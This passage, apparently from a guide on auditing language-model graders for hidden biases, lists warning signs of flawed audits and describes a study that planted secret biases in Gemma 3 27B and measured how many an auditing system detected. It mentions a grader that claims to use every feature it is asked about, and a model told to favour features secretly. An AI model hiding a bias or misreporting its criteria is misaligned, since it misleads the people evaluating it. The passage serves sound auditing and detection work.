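- Placebo edits change the scores as much as the real ones, so the grader may be reacting to any change at all. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) warns that even noise in spelling and punctuation can distort measurements of bias.
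- Adding a feature and removing it both raise the score. The editing model is probably improving the text in some other way.
- The grader agrees that it uses every feature the auditor asks about, including those with no measured effect.
- Nearly every suspected feature passes the test, which usually means that the test has no proper threshold.
- An effect disappears in a fresh set of answers. The auditor may have tested the hypothesis on the same answers that suggested it.
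- The self-report matches the effects only after the auditor redefines one of the criteria.

An audit that finds nothing may be too weak, and the auditor can check this by planting a bias. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise 20 features, secretly or openly. Their system detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed six because the model that checked the reasoning wrongly counted ordinary financial terms as mentions of the feature. A bias from an explicit instruction may be easier to detect than one learned in training, so an audit that finds planted biases could still miss learned ones.
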